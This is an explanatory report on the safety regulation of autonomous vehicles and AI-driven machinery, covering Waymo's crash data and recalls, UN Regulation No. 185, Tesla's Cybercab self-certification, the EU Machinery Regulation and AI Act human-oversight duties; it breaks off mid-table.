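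Waymo's own staff wrote many of the studies behind its figures. Liu said he had seen no "unbiased, transparent analysis" of the industry's safety. Waymo replied that it publishes its crash and location data for anyone to download, and several of its papers have passed peer review. The later IIHS study partly answers Liu's objection, although it also had to use Waymo's own mileage figures. Other companies release little or no mileage data, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion", according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

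Even a perfect comparison with the average human driver might set too low a bar, because that average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) makes this complaint in its title. A sober, attentive driver would be a harder test, closer to the "competent and careful" driver in United Nations rules. Waymo models such a driver in some of its simulations, but it cannot do the same for crash rates because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

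### Fewer crashes and a repeated error

Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes where average drivers would have had about 1,024, but they repeatedly drove past stopped school buses. Both can be true because an illegal pass rarely ends in a collision.

Suppose a fleet meets 20,000 stopped school buses a year and illegally passes 1% of them, while human drivers would pass 0.1%. The fleet makes 200 illegal passes instead of 20. If one pass in 10,000 hits a child, the fleet will hit a child about once in 50 years. Injury figures would therefore show almost no sign of the problem, even though the fleet passes stopped buses ten times as often as people do. A bus also follows the same route every school day, so a car that misreads one stop may misread it again the next morning.

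A rare situation can also make a normally safe response dangerous. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a robotaxi belonging to General Motors' Cruise. The robotaxi then pulled over to the kerb, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually a good way to reach a minimal risk condition, and a fleet could do it safely thousands of times before encountering a case like this.

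Finding such errors requires a failure rate for each hazard, such as illegal passes per stopped school bus, as well as crashes per mile. Waymo publishes its miles and crashes but not how many stopped school buses its cars encounter, so Koopman could make only a rough comparison with human drivers.

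## Rules a machine must meet before it is sold or used

Laws differ on who must examine a maker's safety evidence before a machine is used around the public. In some places, an authority approves the design first. In others, the maker takes the design to an independent testing body, or declares that the machine complies and leaves the regulator to check later.

| Route | Who judges before release | Examples | Main weakness |
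|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by an authority | A government body | Cars in Europe and Japan; driverless services in California; surgical robots in the United States | The authority relies on evidence that the maker chose and supplied |
| Third-party assessment | A testing body that a government has designated | EU machines with "self-evolving" safety functions | The maker picks and pays the assessor |
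| Self-certification | The maker | Cars in the United States; most machinery in the EU | The public may be the first to meet a mistake |

A company that certifies its own machines may face strict rules or loose ones. American carmakers certify their own cars, but the cars must meet detailed federal standards for brakes, airbags and crash protection. No federal standard covers how an automated system drives, so a company can certify a robotaxi without showing that it stops for school buses.

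### The United Nations rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body where governments agree on common vehicle rules, voted for two regulations with matching technical content. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement among countries that mostly use type approval, including the EU members, Japan and South Korea. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada.

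Countries that apply a UN Regulation recognise each other's approvals, so a maker needs only one approval among them. By contrast, a global technical regulation is a template that each country must write into its own law before it has legal force there (Inside Global Tech, 2026). Twelve parties, including the United States, China and the EU, voted for the global text, and Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

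Neither text binds carmakers yet. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft Regulation No. 185 on 30 July. It becomes law six months after the notice, around 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the parties object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a start date about a month after the vote, which does not match the formal notice.

The rules cover automated driving systems from Level 3 upwards in cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. A maker seeking approval under Regulation No. 185 has to do the following:

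1. Set up a safety management system, meaning company procedures for finding and reducing risks from design until the last vehicle leaves the road.
2. Test the driving system in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, and show that the simulator is credible.
3. Write a safety case arguing that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a "competent and careful" human driver.
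4. Submit the case and the procedures to the approval authority, which also audits the maker's choice of scenarios.
5. Monitor the vehicles after release and report significant safety events.

Each vehicle must also carry a data recorder.

Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely more on these procedures than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This makes sense for learned models, because makers can tune a vehicle to a fixed set of tests. However, two authorities may read the same safety case differently, and a maker may apply to the more lenient one. When Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements for approval authorities would also apply to authorities that merely receive another country's approval, Britain answered that they apply only to the authority granting it. The approval system therefore depends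 heavily on the weakest authority that grants approvals, and on a guidance document meant to harmonise authorities' judgements, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists for the forum's November session.

### What a competent and careful driver would do

No crash rate exists for "competent and careful" drivers alone, so an authority needs another way to apply the phrase. Guidance in UN Regulation No. 157, an older rule for lane-keeping systems, puts numbers on it using a model driver. This driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge a risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking and 0.6 seconds more to reach full braking of 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

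Suppose the vehicle ahead swerves out of the lane and reveals a stationary car, and the model driver is travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph):

| Phase | Distance |
|---|---|
| Judging the risk and reacting (1.15 s) | 23.0 m |
| Braking builds up (0.6 s) | 11.5 m |
| Full braking to a stop | 20.7 m |
| Total | 55.2 m |

If the stationary car is 60 metres away, the model driver stops in time, so an automated system must too. At 40 metres, the model driver hits the car at about 15 m/s. A system that did the same would match the benchmark, although a machine with faster reactions could do much better.

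A model like this works for braking, but it does not help an authority decide whether a careful driver would have noticed a stop arm half hidden by a van or left a longer gap in the first place. Regulation No. 185 covers city driving as well as motorways, so the maker has to answer many questions of that kind in its safety case using argument and judgement.

### Self-certification and the Cybercab

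In the United States, a maker can sell a vehicle once it certifies that the vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. NHTSA does not examine the vehicle beforehand. Centrum.cz's *Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály, Tesla ho přesto sama certifikovala* (2026) explains that a maker may not lawfully issue the certificate if, exercising reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading.

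Tesla began charging for Cybercab rides in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit the same day to examine the process and data behind Tesla's certification of the vehicle, and how far that certification relied on Tesla deciding that some standards did not apply (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The agency estimated that there were 1,000 vehicles, though Texas had registered only 45 at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe*.

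The clearest difficulty is the brake standard, FMVSS 135, which requires a foot control for the service brakes, whereas the Cybercab has no pedals. Other standards are written for a driver who looks at mirrors and warning lights. On 10 September NHTSA sent Tesla 21 questions, including whether it had fitted temporary controls for the certification tests and then removed them, which might break a separate rule against disabling safety equipment.

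Tesla replied by the 30 October deadline and asked NHTSA to keep the whole answer confidential. Only a 30-page guide for emergency crews was public, according to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*. Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, found no information in the public reply. By early November NHTSA had not found that the car broke any standard.

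Tesla's reasoning is therefore unknown, but the obvious argument is that a rule about a driver's pedal cannot apply to a car with no driver. In June, NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for hand or foot brake controls in vehicles that no human will ever drive, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). This counts against the argument, because the change would be largely unnecessary if the standard already excluded such vehicles, though agencies sometimes amend a rule just to remove doubt.

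Meanwhile, the cars carry passengers. If Tesla fails to answer the questions properly, it would face a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. At the maximum daily penalty, a single continuing violation would take nearly 14 years to reach that cap.

The audit will not show whether the Cybercab drives well. Even the proposed brake standard would cover only stopping distance, and NHTSA calls braking at the right moment "an independent question".

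### The exemption route that Zoox took

Amazon's Zoox, whose taxi also lacks a steering wheel and pedals, instead applied for an exemption in September 2025. On 31 July 2026, NHTSA exempted it from parts of eight standards for two years and up to 2,500 vehicles a year. NHTSA's legal ground was that full compliance would stop Zoox from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as a compliant one.

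The grant has continuing conditions. NHTSA will issue "Operational Authorizations" that can widen as the driving system matures. These let the agency assess driving ability, which its ordinary standards don't cover. The approach resembles California's practice of expanding the operating domain in steps. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* presents this combination of overall safety and continuing oversight as the emerging American model.

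| | Tesla Cybercab | Zoox |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's position | Meets every applicable standard | Does not meet parts of eight |
| Check before paid rides | None at federal level | About ten months of review, with public comments |
| Limit on numbers | None | 2,500 a year |
| Federal oversight of where it drives | None in advance | Operational Authorizations |

Tesla, which claimed its vehicle complied, avoided the cap and closer supervision accepted by the company that admitted its vehicle did not, at least until the audit ends. If the audit goes Tesla's way, other makers will have a reason to copy it. NHTSA wants to remove the problem by rewriting the standards, and expects that individual exemptions may then no longer be necessary. That would make it easier to bring pedal-free cars to market, so any rule about driving behaviour would matter more.

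### Congress and the states

The UN approach would fit awkwardly into American law because Congress requires federal vehicle standards to be objective. A maker must be able to tell from a test whether its car passes, and a judgement about whether a safety case is persuasive may not qualify. NHTSA has begun work on objective driving-competency standards but has not issued any. In June 2026 it withdrew AV STEP, a voluntary oversight programme from the previous administration. Industry had expected few companies to join, and safety groups had objected that a voluntary scheme was too weak.

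The SELF DRIVE Act would avoid the difficulty by directing NHTSA to require a safety case. The case would have to address cybersecurity, how the system drives, how it responds to emergency vehicles and school buses, and whether it obeys local traffic laws, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup on February 10, 2026* (2026). The bill would also allow makers to leave out manual controls.

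The bill advanced by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026. Debbie Dingell, the Michigan Democrat who had co-sponsored it, withdrew her support and voted no, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). The main dispute is over the bill's pre-emption of state laws on autonomous vehicles. Waymo's industry group backed the bill and unions opposed it (Bloomberg Government, *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads*, 2026). The bill was still pending in June, and in October Aued (2026), in *Tuesday's Headlines Do the Robot*, described cities and states as acting where Congress had not. If Congress does not pass the bill before the present term ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

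Pre-emption matters because the states now do most of the checking of how the vehicles drive. California's rules of April 2026 require test miles and a safety case, which amounts to approval by an authority, and the authority can also restrict a fleet later. Texas requires less: since 28 May 2026 a commercial operator has needed state authorisation, for which it must declare that the vehicle complies with federal rules, is insured, has a recorder and can reach a minimal risk condition (Centrum.cz's *Tesla Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály a přesto už jezdí po ulicích* (2026)). A false federal certificate would therefore also undermine the Texas authorisation.

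A federal safety-case rule might be stricter than the Texas scheme but weaker than California's. If federal law overrode both state schemes before NHTSA had written its rule, there would be little advance scrutiny anywhere in the meantime.

### Britain, the EU and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 regulates the vehicle and the service separately. The government authorises a vehicle if it can drive itself safely and legally, judged against principles that must aim for at least the safety of "careful and competent" human drivers. An "authorised self-driving entity", usually the maker or developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. A company running vehicles with nobody on board in charge needs a separate operator's licence. The scheme depends on secondary legislation, which Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, listed as unfinished in July 2026. He expects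 the UN rules to supply much of the technical content.

The EU has had its own type-approval procedure for fully automated vehicles since 2022, and lawyers expect it to add Regulation No. 185 soon after the regulation takes effect. A Cybercab with only an American certificate could not be sold in the EU.

China also approves vehicles before use. Under a pilot programme that four ministries began in November 2023, a maker and the company that will use the vehicles apply together, and the authorities approve the vehicles for limited roads after testing and a safety assessment. The two Level 3 cars conditionally approved in December 2025 came through this kind of scheme. China's delegate told the UN forum that a national regulation would build on the global draft and add more detailed provisions, so the Chinese version may contain more fixed tests.

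### European machinery from January 2027

The EU's Machinery Regulation covers factory and warehouse robots, as well as many self-driving machines that stay off public roads. It replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027 with no transition period, according to *The new European Machinery Regulation*, a page by Germany's federal institute for occupational safety (BAuA). Road vehicles and farm tractors have their own type-approval laws, and medical-device law covers surgical robots.

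Makers certify most machinery themselves by assessing the risks, compiling a technical file, declaring that the machine complies and attaching the CE mark. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) lists six categories that an independent body must assess. Four are familiar workshop hazards such as vehicle lifts. The other two are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines with such systems built in. The independent body may examine a sample of the design, audit the maker's whole quality system, or inspect each unit.

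The rule on outside assessment covers only learned systems that ensure a safety function. Suppose a vision-language-action model moves a robot arm, and an ordinary laser scanner stops the arm when someone comes close. The model has no safety function, so the maker can certify the whole cell without an outside assessor, however unpredictable the arm's movements are. If the maker replaces the scanner with a camera and a learned model that recognises people, an outside assessor may have to check that model. Designers therefore have a legal reason, as well as an engineering one, to keep the safety filter simple and separate.

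### What "self-evolving behaviour" covers

The Regulation does not define the term, which clearly covers systems that keep learning in use. It is disputed whether the term also covers frozen models, which changed during training but no longer do. The answer affects nearly every product because few machines keep learning in use.

The testing company Intertek (2025) favours the wide reading of "self-evolving", which covers a fixed neural network that detects anomalies in a factory and a reinforcement learning model frozen before sale. It argues that the risk in a learned model comes from behaviour that nobody specified, and that freezing the parameters doesn't remove that risk. Testing companies would gain work from this reading, but the argument fits the way such models fail.

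The Regulation's wording suggests a narrower reading, in which "self-evolving" refers to machines whose behaviour changes after sale. If every model produced by machine learning were "self-evolving", the term would add nothing to "using machine learning approaches", which follows it. The Regulation also requires manufacturers to assess hazards that may arise from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour during its life, which describes a machine that changes after sale.

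The narrow reading seems more natural but protects workers less well. Suppose a frozen model fails to detect a person lying on the floor. On the narrow reading, the maker alone judges whether the model's tests were good enough, while a model that keeps adjusting itself would go to a testing body even if it detected people better. Until the Commission or a court settles the matter, a cautious maker can still send a frozen safety model to a testing body, though this takes time and the maker must pay fees.

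The same dispute affects the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act treats AI that is a safety component of a product, or is itself the product, as high-risk if product law requires third-party assessment. On the narrow reading, a frozen model that detects people could escape both that assessment and the Act's extra duties for high-risk AI.

### Limits on task, movement and remote supervision

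The control system of any machine with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must meet the following requirements, whoever assesses the machine. The system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. The maker must set limits on any change to a safety function, including changes during learning, and cover them in the risk assessment.

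For a robot arm, the movement space might be a box two metres wide, enforced by a controller that tracks the position of each joint. Protecting a hand inside the box still takes the separation distances and force limits described earlier, which other parts of the Regulation require in general terms.

Mobile machines that drive themselves must either work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices, or carry devices that detect nearby people, domestic animals and other obstacles, or do both. A small driverless robot in an open field therefore has to rely on detection.

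The Regulation also requires that a remote supervisor of such a machine receive a full and accurate picture of its operation, movement and position, and alerts about present or approaching danger. The supervisor may stop the machine remotely, but may remotely start it or move it to a safe position only while able to see the machine and its working area, directly or through a camera. The machine must not run when the supervisory function is off.

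These powers are narrower than those of a robotaxi's remote assistant, who may suggest a new path. A farmer who gets an image of an obstacle and presses "continue" would be using the function as the law describes it. The law doesn't limit how many machines one person supervises, so the overload problem in the six-tractor example is left to the employer.

### The Digital Omnibus and machinery

The AI Act sorts product laws into two lists. For products covered by the first, its duties for high-risk AI apply directly, alongside the product law. For products covered by the second, such as cars and aircraft, regulators must take the AI Act's requirements into account when they write sector rules. Machinery was on the first list until the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved it to the second. The regulation was published on 24 July 2026,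 and the change took effect on 27 July.

The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that Parliament or the member states can veto within two months. The act must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy, quality systems, logs, monitoring and incident reports. It must apply by 2 August 2028, when the same duties start to apply to products still on the first list.

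Industry's case is that the old rules duplicated each other. For example, two laws with separate requirements would have covered a warehouse vehicle's anti-collision system that uses a learned model. One law and one assessment should now cover it, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks. EUROGIP describes the aim as reorganising the duties rather than dropping them. The rules were also delayed because standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that makers need to comply.

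The objection is that the AI Act's requirements for machinery were already law and needed only a start date, while the new ones are promised but do not exist yet. EUROGIP concedes that their effect will depend on what the Commission writes. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standard-setting, reports that the change came at short notice and was long contentious. Parliament passed the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and promised an equivalent level of health and safety (European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026)).

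The concern about makers' duties is justified but limited, because the Omnibus requires a level of protection "consistent with" the AI Act, so the Commission cannot lawfully leave out whole subjects. A delay past August 2028 would do more harm, since only the Machinery Regulation's general requirements would apply in the meantime.

The rules for employers have a clearer gap, because the list of provisions that the Commission must carry over omits Article 26 of the AI Act. That article requires an organisation using a high-risk system to assign oversight of that system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Machinery Regulation mostly binds makers and sellers, so a factory owner's duty to staff the oversight properly now depends on workplace law.

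A second change narrows what counts as a safety component. The maker's intended purpose now has more weight, and an AI system intended solely for convenience, automation or better performance has no safety function. According to Parliament's summary, this exclusion holds only if a malfunction poses no risk to health or safety. Much will depend on how strictly authorities apply that condition to a model that plans a robot's path. The maker may call the model a productivity tool, although a bad path can break someone's arm.

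To avoid liability until new standards exist, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and to consider the state of science and technology. Makers may also use standards written for the AI Act as evidence that their machines meet the Machinery Regulation's AI requirements.

### Human oversight under Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and its setting. The maker builds them in, or specifies them for the user to put in place. The people in charge must be able to:

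- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override it;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Halting "in a safe state" matters most for physical machines. If a surgical robot is closing a wound by itself, freezing with the needle in the tissue may be the wrong response. The maker would have to define a safe state for each stage of the operation, perhaps releasing the needle or holding it steady until the surgeon takes over. Article 14 does not set a minimum warning time or a maximum number of machines per supervisor. It also relies on supervisors to resist automation bias, though evidence from partly automated cars suggests that awareness alone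 does not prevent it.

It applies directly to fewer machines than its general wording suggests:

| Machine in the EU | Source of the oversight duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical robot whose safety depends on AI and which needs outside assessment | Article 14 itself | 2 August 2028 |
| Factory or warehouse robot with high-risk AI | The Commission's delegated act, which must reflect Article 14 | By 2 August 2028 |
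| Driverless mobile machine off the road | Supervision rules in the Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| Car, lorry or tractor | Type-approval rules, which must take Article 14 into account when the Commission adds AI requirements | When the Commission adopts them |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight, would add little for most of today's surgical robots because a surgeon already directs them throughout. A duty of constant human oversight would not suit a Level 4 taxi, and Germany's requirement for a technical supervisor is a better model for those vehicles.

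### Duties of the employer

A machine can meet every product rule and still be dangerous in a particular building. In the United States, the "general duty clause" of the Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. The federal agency that enforces the Act has no specific standard for robots. A warehouse that sends mechanics in among moving robots would probably breach the clause, because the industry has long known of that danger. An unusual failure of a learned model may not count as "recognised" until it has hurt someone or the maker has warned of it.

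The EU's work equipment directive, 2009/104/EC, requires employers to choose equipment that suits the work and the conditions on site. Where safety depends on how a machine is installed, a competent person must inspect it before first use and again after a move to a new location. Modification work that could affect safety also requires a special inspection. A new version of a robot's learned model could reasonably count as such work, although the directive does not mention software updates.

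## Monitoring, updates, recalls and restrictions after release

A software update can fix or introduce a fault in thousands of machines within days. Waymo's taxis provide the best-documented examples of both. Since May 2025 the company has filed at least six recall reports with NHTSA about its driving software.

### The correction cycle

Companies correct conventional software and learned models in the same order, but a learned model makes each step harder.

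| Step | What the company does | What a learned model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Searches logs, complaints and police reports for bad events | A wrong choice produces no error message, and a model that searches the logs may share the driving model's blind spots |
| Report | Tells the regulator, where the law requires it | With no written rule to compare against, an odd choice is hard to classify as a defect |
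| Find the cause | Replays the event and tests each component | Several features of the training may have contributed |
| Change the system | Retrains the model, or adds a written rule | Retraining may not produce the intended behaviour, and a rule covers only cases its author foresaw |
| Test for new errors | Repeats old tests and adds new ones | Behaviour can change in unrelated situations, so engineers can't test only what they meant to change |
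| Release | Updates a few vehicles, then the rest | Every vehicle gets the same new weaknesses |
| Check in use | Counts whether the event happens again | Rare errors need many encounters before their absence means much |

The check in use can take the longest. A fleet that met 20,000 stopped school buses in a 36-week school year would need more than five school weeks to collect the 3,000 clean encounters in the example safety case. If the target were one illegal pass in 10,000 encounters instead of one in 1,000, the fleet would need one and a half school years.

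### The school-bus recall

Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025 the company released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo gave this explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

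The feature had been there before without causing this behaviour. A change elsewhere in the software caused the problem, so an engineer who tested only the accuracy of the new predictions could have found an improvement and missed the fault.

The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then continued before the stop arm had retracted. This was the first event that Waymo traced to the fault. Waymo found the event through its own monitoring, and nobody issued a citation.

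NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a media report from Atlanta. A Waymo car there had driven round a stopped school bus, passing its extended crossing arm while students were getting off. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA concluded that "the likelihood of other prior similar incidents is high".

Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October. On 30 October an internal committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next scheduled release. The cars received it between 5 and 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event.

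Austin's school district was not reassured, and on 20 November it asked Waymo to keep its cars away at pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo refused. In one incident the district described, a Waymo car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road, according to Michigan Public (2025). Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked Waymo whether it would comply with the district's request and whether it planned a recall.

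Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 2 December, after looking at how often human drivers pass stopped buses. The company filed it on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. All of them already had the new software, so the recall changed nothing on the road, but it put Waymo's explanation on the public record and gave NHTSA a stated remedy to check. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better". Waymo also believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

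There were already reasons to doubt that the update had solved the problem. The district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, though some may have involved cars still waiting for the update. By 1 December it had counted 20 citations since the start of the school year, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, so the other eight probably had different causes. The incident of 12 January 2026 certainly had a different cause, because that car moved off in response to a remote assistant's wrong answer.

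### Did the school-bus remedy work?

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal check on whether a remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA found that most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished the software update. The agency has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

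Outsiders cannot work out the incident rate from the fact that a majority of incidents came after the update, because they don't have the total. If there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the update was complete and 24 in the next 15 school weeks, more than half would have come after the remedy, yet the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.2 to 1.6. The update would have helped without solving the problem. But a majority after the update is equally consistent with no improvement.

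Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March is also hard to interpret. Schools close for the summer, and an illegal pass can go without a citation, as the first event Waymo traced to the fault did. But the bus in the January incident had cameras that record drivers who pass its stop arms. If most of Austin's buses have them, several months of term without a citation there would be evidence of improvement.

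The query will also cover the causes of the later incidents. If remote assistants caused them, or the cars failed to recognise the buses, the software may have corrected the fault named in the recall even though the cars kept breaking the same law.

### The freeway recall and California's ban

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives Waymo's own account of what went wrong the following spring. For the autumn, the table draws on Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) and takes its counts of closed-lane incidents from AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026).

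| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars in Phoenix drive past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones |
| 20 April | Waymo begins a review, then restricts freeway driving until it has improved how cars respond to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
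| 12 June | Waymo files a recall of 3,871 vehicles |
| 16–29 June | All driverless vehicles receive new software; freeway service begins to resume on 25 June |
| 1 October–6 November | Eight incidents in closed freeway lanes |
| 5 November | Three cars enter an active work zone on US 101 near Burlingame, California |
| 6 November | A car in San Francisco tries to pass highway patrol vehicles that are holding back traffic |
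| 9 November | Three more closed-lane incidents |
| 11 November | California bars driverless Waymo cars from its freeways; Waymo suspends freeway rides in every market |
| 19 November | Waymo files two more recalls |

None of the work-zone incidents caused a collision or an injury, but they could be frightening. Elliot Slade, who rode through a work zone with his fiancée in May, told CBS News that the car sped up with police lights visible ahead and that he expected to die (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Road workers inside the cones had less protection than passengers did.

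The June update made the cars better at recognising work zones, gave those zones more priority over other freeway hazards, and slowed the cars when they might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered one. Needless slowing on a freeway is dangerous, so engineers have to test whether the cars still miss closures and whether they now mistake a few stray cones for a work zone.

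It is unclear whether the autumn incidents had the same cause as those in spring, though the danger to people working in closed lanes is the same either way. Waymo filed a new recall for the autumn incidents and described the circumstances as unusual, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. California's DMV saw a pattern. It called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the new incursions came after Waymo had taken corrective action.

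Waymo also reacted more slowly the second time. In May it restricted freeway driving the day after the seven incursions. In November it kept carrying passengers on freeways for six days after the Burlingame incident, and three more cars entered closed lanes in that time. It stopped the day the DMV acted. The company said the work-zone encounters had involved no injuries or collisions and that it was working with the state to resume service.

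Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the closed-lane recall covers all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. The software remedy was not ready in late November, so the interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

The other recall filed that day concerned officers who direct traffic by hand. On 8 May an officer signalled a Waymo car to stop at an intersection, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer, and because the intersection looked clear, the car moved forward and crashed. Waymo sent out a correction between mid-September and 6 November, so the last cars received it almost six months after the crash.

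### Crash reports, recalls, permits and pauses

NHTSA's 2021 Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance. They must report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or injure a pedestrian, within five days, and less serious crashes of driverless vehicles monthly. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation within days into whether the car had been cautious enough near a school at drop-off time.

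The order did little in the school-bus and freeway cases, because the cars hit nothing. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta school-bus case from the media, and videos on social media drew attention to the car that tried to pass the highway patrol. Requiring companies to report certain traffic violations, such as passing a stopped school bus or entering a closed lane, would fill this gap. They would have to search their logs for these events, which Waymo already does to some extent.

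The value of a report also depends on what the company includes in it. NHTSA fined General Motors' Cruise $1.5 million because its first reports on the October 2023 crash in San Francisco omitted that the robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian.

A recall begins when the maker decides that its vehicles have a safety defect. The maker then has five working days from that decision, not from the first malfunction, to tell NHTSA. NHTSA can order a recall but rarely needs to, because makers usually act once an investigation is under way. Afterwards the maker must file eight quarterly reports and three annual ones, a requirement NHTSA reminded Waymo of in *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026).

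A recall does not by itself take vehicles off the road, and NHTSA does not have to approve the remedy before the company uses it. Waymo owns its cars, so it has no outside owners to notify or dealers to involve. A company can file a recall long after it has fixed the problem. In May 2025, Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles over software it had replaced the previous November.

A permit gives a state more direct control. The DMV's order covers both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The order stays in force until Waymo shows that its cars can handle work zones and emergency vehicles. California went further with Cruise, suspending both its deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit three weeks after its crash, according to the California State Assembly. NHTSA has no general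 permit to restrict, although the conditions on Zoox's exemption give it something similar for that company.

| Tool | Who can use it | What sets it off | Speed in these cases | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash report | The company must file; NHTSA can investigate | A crash | Up to five days if serious | Dangerous acts that end without a crash |
| Recall | The maker, or NHTSA by order | A safety defect | 25 days after the May freeway incidents; 11 weeks after the first known school-bus event | The vehicles may keep running |
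| Permit restriction | A state or other authority that issues permits | The authority's judgement that the service is unsafe | Six days after the Burlingame incident | Has no force outside that territory |
| Voluntary pause | The company | Its own judgement | Same day in one case, next day in another | The company can lift it when it likes |

The fastest response came after an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater on a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. The car had detected the water and slowed down, but it did not stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo changed its maps and weather controls the same day to keep its cars away from faster roads at risk of flooding. This narrowed the operating domain without changing the learned model. It did not fully solve the problem, and Waymo had to pause service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded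 streets.

Koopman welcomed the California ban as "more of a firm hand than we've seen before", according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). He also noted that freeways matter commercially because they lead to airports. That gives a company a reason to resume freeway service early, which is an argument for letting someone else decide when a pause ends.

### When an update needs a fresh assessment

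American law does not require NHTSA approval for updates to a car's driving software, so Waymo needed no federal permission for its August 2025 release. California asks for an updated safety case when a company expands its operating domain or makes certain other changes. Elsewhere, whether an update needs approval depends on what it affects and whether the maker planned it.

| Rules | An update needs a fresh assessment if | Who judges this first |
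|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 156 (vehicle software) | It affects something that the vehicle's type approval covers | The maker, under procedures that an authority has audited |
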